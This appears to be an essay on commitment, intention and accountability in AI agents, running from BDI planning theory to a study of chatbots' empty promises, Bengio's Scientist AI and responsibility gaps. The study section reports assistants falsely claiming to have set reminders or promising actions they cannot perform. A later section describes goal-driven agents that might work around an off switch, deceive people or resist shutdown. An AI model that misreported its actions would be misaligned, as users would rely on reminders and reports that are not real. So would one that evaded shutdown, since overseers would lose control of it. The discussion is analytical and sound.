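If belief and accountability depend on commitment, then a system that people rely on must represent what it has committed to do as well as what is likely to happen. Suppose a pharmacy's delivery robot is carrying insulin to a clinic that needs it by five o'clock. At four, the robot estimates that it has a 70 per cent chance of arriving in time. It would make the same estimate if it merely happened to be driving that way. But if it has committed to delivering the insulin, it should look for a faster route and warn the clinic if its chances get much worse. To do this, it needs a record of its commitment, which a forecast of its journey doesn't contain.

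Someone who thinks prediction is enough for belief can accept this too, since the robot needs the record whether or not it believes anything. The argument is therefore better as advice to engineers than as a claim about the nature of belief.

### Plans for agents with limited time

Computer scientists have been building commitments into software since the 1980s, partly because calculation takes time. An agent with unlimited speed could work out at every moment which act had the highest expected utility. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the longer a real agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that make its answer outdated.

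Their solution is that the agent settles on plans and uses them to limit further thinking. Once the robot plans to reach the clinic by five, it only has to work out how to get there. It can ignore a request to be across town at five, and make other arrangements on the assumption that it will be at the clinic. Bratman, in *Rational Planning Agency*, adds that such plans help people coordinate with one another as well as organise their own lives over time.

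Plans should be stable, or they would not save any thinking. They should also be partial, because nobody can foresee everything. For example, a robot can wait to choose a bridge until it sees the traffic.

Bratman and colleagues describe a belief-desire-intention architecture, which stores an agent's intentions separately from its beliefs and desires. It works roughly as follows:

1. One component proposes ways of completing existing plans, and another proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings.
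2. A filter removes options that conflict with existing plans.
3. An override lets some conflicting options through if they meet conditions set in advance, such as an emergency.
4. The agent weighs the remaining options, and its choice becomes a new intention.

An agent with a good filter will sometimes miss a better option. Suppose the robot receives thirty conflicting requests on its way, and considering each would take two minutes. Only one is worth accepting, and it would save ten minutes. The robot would spend an hour considering them all to save ten minutes, so its designers were right to make it ignore them.

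In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to specify when an agent may drop a goal. In their theory, an agent has a *persistent goal* if:

- it has chosen that something should become true later;
- it believes that this is not true yet;
- it will not give up the goal before it believes either that the thing is true or that it never will be.

The robot may therefore stop trying once the insulin is at the clinic, or once it believes delivery is impossible. It must not stop just because its chance of success has fallen from 70 per cent to 10. Such an agent is fanatical, since it would keep trying even if the clinic no longer wanted the insulin. A milder version ties the goal to a reason, so the robot may also stop when it no longer believes the clinic needs the insulin.

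The theory also distinguishes what an agent intends from what it expects to happen as a result. The robot intends to reach the clinic and expects to drain its battery on the way. If someone closed the bridge, it would look for another route, but if a technician replaced the battery, it would not try to drain the new one.

An agent's intentions also have to fit together. In van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, a household robot called Bobby can afford to buy food or cleaning equipment but not both. It may intend either purchase, but it may not intend both, because an agent must not disbelieve that its intended acts are jointly possible:

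$$SB \nvdash \neg\,\text{Cohere}(I)$$

Here $SB$ is the set of Bobby's beliefs about what could happen, whatever it decides to do, and $I$ is the set of its intentions. $\text{Cohere}(I)$ states that the conditions for carrying out all of those intentions could all be true at once. The formula requires that the beliefs in $SB$ not imply that $\text{Cohere}(I)$ is false. Bobby doesn't have to believe that it has enough money for the food, as long as it doesn't believe that it has too little.

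Once Bobby intends to buy food, it also expects to have food later. van Zee and colleagues call such expectations "weak beliefs" and separate them from the beliefs in $SB$, which a new intention can't change. This separation prevents wishful thinking and builds into the software a distinction that Velleman's account of intention blurred, between expecting something on the evidence and expecting it because one intends to do it. But the theory leaves out actions with uncertain effects, so it can't represent the cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop but doubts that she will.

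The rule about joint possibility is also weak. If Bobby could rob a bank between the two purchases, it could afford both, so its intentions would pass the test. They might even imply that it will rob the bank. Van Zee and colleagues raise this problem themselves.

### Commitments to someone else

A persistent goal commits an agent to acting, but the agent doesn't owe that commitment to anyone else. Yoav Shoham's *Agent-oriented programming* (1993) gave software agents obligations to one another, and treated an agent's decision as an obligation to itself. Munindar Singh, who had found inconsistencies in Cohen and Levesque's logic, developed a theory of social commitments, which one agent owes to another. One reason to prefer this theory is that companies whose programs trade with one another can't inspect the intentions of each other's programs, but they can all read the messages the programs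 exchange.

A social commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a content. Suppose a pharmacy tells a clinic that it will deliver insulin by five if the clinic pays by noon. The pharmacy is the debtor and the clinic is the creditor. Payment by noon is the condition and delivery by five is the content.

| What happens | What becomes of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy makes the offer | Created, but conditional |
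| Noon passes without payment | Lapses, and nobody is at fault |
| The clinic pays at eleven | Now unconditional |
| The insulin arrives at half past four | Discharged |
| The pharmacy calls at two to withdraw | Cancelled by the debtor |
| The clinic finds a spare box and lets the pharmacy off | Released by the creditor |
| Five o'clock passes without insulin | Violated |

If the pharmacy cancels, the rules might require it to refund the clinic, which would be a new commitment. The pharmacy could also hand the delivery over to a courier, but only if the courier agreed.

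A commitment and the goal of fulfilling it can end at different times. If a flood closes every road, the robot may reasonably conclude that it can't deliver the insulin and give up its persistent goal, but the pharmacy still owes the clinic insulin, or at least an explanation. If the clinic releases the pharmacy and nobody tells the robot, the robot's goal outlasts the commitment. An agent's goals therefore don't determine what anyone owes, so engineers need to record both goals and commitments.

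### Assistants that promise what they cannot do

Chatbots make promises without either kind of record. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) examines assistants that say things like "I'll remind you tomorrow" although they won't run again until the user writes. Such a promise is an *empty commitment* if nothing in the assistant's tools or software could carry it out. The assistant may lack the means (it has no email), it may not be running at the time, or someone else may have to act and the assistant has no way to arrange that.

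Tang and colleagues distinguish this from two other failures. An assistant makes a *false action claim* if it says it has set a reminder when it hasn't. It makes an *unanchored* promise if it promises a reminder and has a tool for setting one, but doesn't use the tool.

They wrote or collected 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and gave them to four fairly small open models in five set-ups. One set-up had no tools, another had only tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. In half of the tests, they told the model in plain words what it could do after the conversation ended. They tested a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, separately. The table gives the percentage of replies that failed in any of the three ways when the model was playing a general assistant.

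| Model | No tools | No tools, but told its limits | With a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 30 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35 | 24 | 15 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Without tools, the four open models failed in 46 per cent of replies, mostly by making empty commitments. The failure rate was highest, at 82 per cent, for requests to remember something for next time. GPT-6.1 Sol usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted.

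These rates are probably too high as estimates of ordinary use. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the replies, including its own, and it counted too many as failures compared with human readers. After correcting for this as fully as possible, the open models' failure rate without tools is still at least 31.5 per cent. Just over half of the requests also came from templates. On requests taken from real commands to voice assistants, about a quarter of replies failed.

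Telling the open models about their limits reduced failures from 46 to 25 per cent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. A stricter instruction, to use the right tool or say no, cut failures by 41 percentage points without tools but only 4 with a scheduler. It also made the models refuse more requests they could have met. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones worked best. This cut failures by about 42 points without tools and 12 with a scheduler, and caused few extra refusals with the scheduler. However, the rewrite only withdraws the promise, so the user still has no reminder.

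The chatbot results show a gap in van Zee and colleagues' rule. A model that knows nothing about when it will run doesn't believe that it can't send a reminder tomorrow, so its promise to send one satisfies the rule but is still empty. The results also fit claim (d), that prediction alone doesn't supply commitment. Giving the models accurate information about what would happen after the conversation made them more honest about their limits, but it didn't get them to do more of what they could.

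A language model's promise to do something later becomes reliable when the model calls a scheduler. A timer, which has no beliefs, then triggers the action, even if the model has no record of the conversation. So a system can keep its promises even though the part that predicts text isn't committed to anything, as long as another part stores the commitment and acts on it.

### A test for normative commitment

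Using a timer to keep a promise doesn't make a system accountable. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes that a capacity he calls meta-reflection would, and that engineers could test for it without first finding out what a system believes. A system has this capacity towards a goal if it changes its strategy when someone changes the limits it works under, and still does as well as the new limits allow.

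An engineer could test the delivery robot by closing a bridge, halving its battery or giving it a misleading map. The engineer could also make the task easier, for example by opening a faster road, and see whether the robot took it. According to Fleig-Goldstein, a robot that kept adapting would have a normative commitment to delivering the insulin, and the conditions that made it fail would show how strong that commitment was. One system is more strongly committed than another if it fails only under some of the conditions that make the other fail. A vegan who would eat meat only when starving is more committed than one who would eat it when starving or to be polite. But if one would eat it only when starving and the other only to be polite, neither is more committed.

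He thinks language models already have weak commitments. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, but GPT-4 kept answering 6. By contrast, some image generators drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when the user complained, and then drew another.

To be accountable, a system needs strong enough commitments to the right norms, such as traffic laws. What counts as strong enough depends on why the system fails to follow them. A driver is excused if he misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously. If he misses it because he is upset about work, he deserves a fine but can keep his licence. If he repeatedly drives drunk, he should lose his licence. Fleig-Goldstein argues that people will have to sort machines' failures in the same way, and that this will be hard because machines fail in unfamiliar ways.

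The proposal depends on the claim that meta-reflection is *sufficient* for normative commitment. One objection is that this attributes commitments to too many things. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to making toast if it worked when unplugged and ordered more bread when it ran out. He even accepts that a stream that flows around rocks has a very weak commitment to flowing downhill. He replies that there is no sharp line in nature, and that weak commitments don't make anything a responsible agent.

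However, the stream doesn't lack strength. A man addicted to a drug may be very good at getting it. When his friends take his money, he borrows more, and when his dealer moves away, he finds another. He easily passes the test for obtaining the drug. Yet he may think he ought to stop, and he would accept criticism for taking the drug, not for failing to get it. On Bilgrami's account, which Fleig-Goldstein quotes with approval, the man's normative commitment is to giving up the drug.

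Fleig-Goldstein could reply that the man is committed to both, much as he says that a machine that recycles only to seem virtuous is committed to recycling as a step towards deceiving people. That is right if "committed" means settled on doing something and persistent about it. But then the test detects practical commitment rather than the normative kind he needed it to detect.

He also considers the objection that a committed agent must be ready to own up to its failures. He answers that meta-reflection is what a system needs to recognise an error as an error. That may be right, but a robot could be capable of meta-reflection about delivering insulin but not about working out what it owes a clinic that had to send a patient to hospital. Meta-reflection is a good test of whether people can rely on a system, but it doesn't show that they can fairly blame it.

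### A system with nothing to pursue

The qualities that make a robot reliable could also make it dangerous. A robot with a persistent goal gives up only when it succeeds or finds the goal impossible, so an order to stop gives it no reason to quit. If it is also good at working around obstacles, it may work around the off switch. This danger is the best argument for the opposite design, the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that developers should build it instead of very capable agents, which could deceive people or resist being switched off because doing so would help them achieve almost any goal.

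A Scientist AI would have two parts. One would form theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would not pursue goals in the world, so it would have nothing to protect from the people running it. It would also explain what people say instead of imitating them. For example, it could estimate how often people who say "I'll remind you tomorrow" go on to do it, without promising anyone a reminder.

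Such a system could still help scientists compare hypotheses, and it could check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an agent wants to run a command on a hospital's computers, and the Scientist AI puts the chance of serious harm at 1 in 5,000. If the hospital blocks every command with a risk above 1 in 10,000, it blocks this one. That threshold makes sense if the hospital thinks allowing the harm would be 9,999 times as bad as blocking a safe command. The hospital has to make that judgment itself, because the Scientist AI supplies only the probability.

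One difficulty with this design is that forecasts can affect what they forecast, like the news reports that set off bank runs in Demski's example. If a gloomy forecast and a reassuring one would each cause the outcome it predicted, accuracy gives the system no basis for choosing between them, yet the choice would determine what happened to the bank. One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody read its forecast. That excludes the forecast's influence from the prediction, but the prediction may be wrong about the real world, where people do read the forecast.

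People can turn a predictor into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which movement would most likely get a robot carrying insulin to a clinic, and connect its answers to the robot's wheels. The robot would then pursue the delivery, even though the predictor had not changed. Whether a system "only predicts" therefore depends on what people attach to it as well as on how it works inside, and the safety of a Scientist AI depends partly on whether people refrain from using it this way.

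### Who answers for the result

People who act on a forecast are responsible for what they do. The hospital is responsible for the risk threshold it sets, just as the Italian official who told the residents of L'Aquila that there was no danger was held responsible for his reassurance. The developers of the Scientist AI are responsible for how carefully they built and tested it. If the AI estimates the risk of a command at 1 in 20,000, the hospital allows the command and harm follows, perhaps nobody is at fault. Even if the AI's forecasts were perfectly accurate, harm would follow in about one of every 20,000 such cases.

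It can be harder to find anyone to blame for what a learning agent does. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people have traditionally held the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person could control what it did. He thought that the makers of a learning machine can't, in principle, predict its behaviour, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

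*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes numerical measures of how intentional an autonomous system's behaviour was, which investigators could apply after the system had caused harm. These measures could help distinguish a car that couldn't have stopped from one that drove as if it aimed to hit a pedestrian. But even a high score wouldn't settle whether to blame the car or the people who trained it.

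Matthias's argument also overstates how much someone must be able to predict to be responsible. A dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite, but she knows that dogs bite, so she is responsible for letting it run loose in a playground. Similarly, a company that can't predict what its agent will do has a reason to limit what the agent can access. If the company took every reasonable precaution and the agent still did harm, there may be nobody to blame, but a law could require the company to pay.

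In October 2026, OpenAI answered at an Australian hearing for its agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Such a company can be asked what it allowed its agent to do, how closely it was watching and what it did when it found out. These questions are about the company's own conduct, so it would have to answer them even if its agent had passed every test of commitment, just as the pharmacy owes the clinic its insulin whatever the robot intended.
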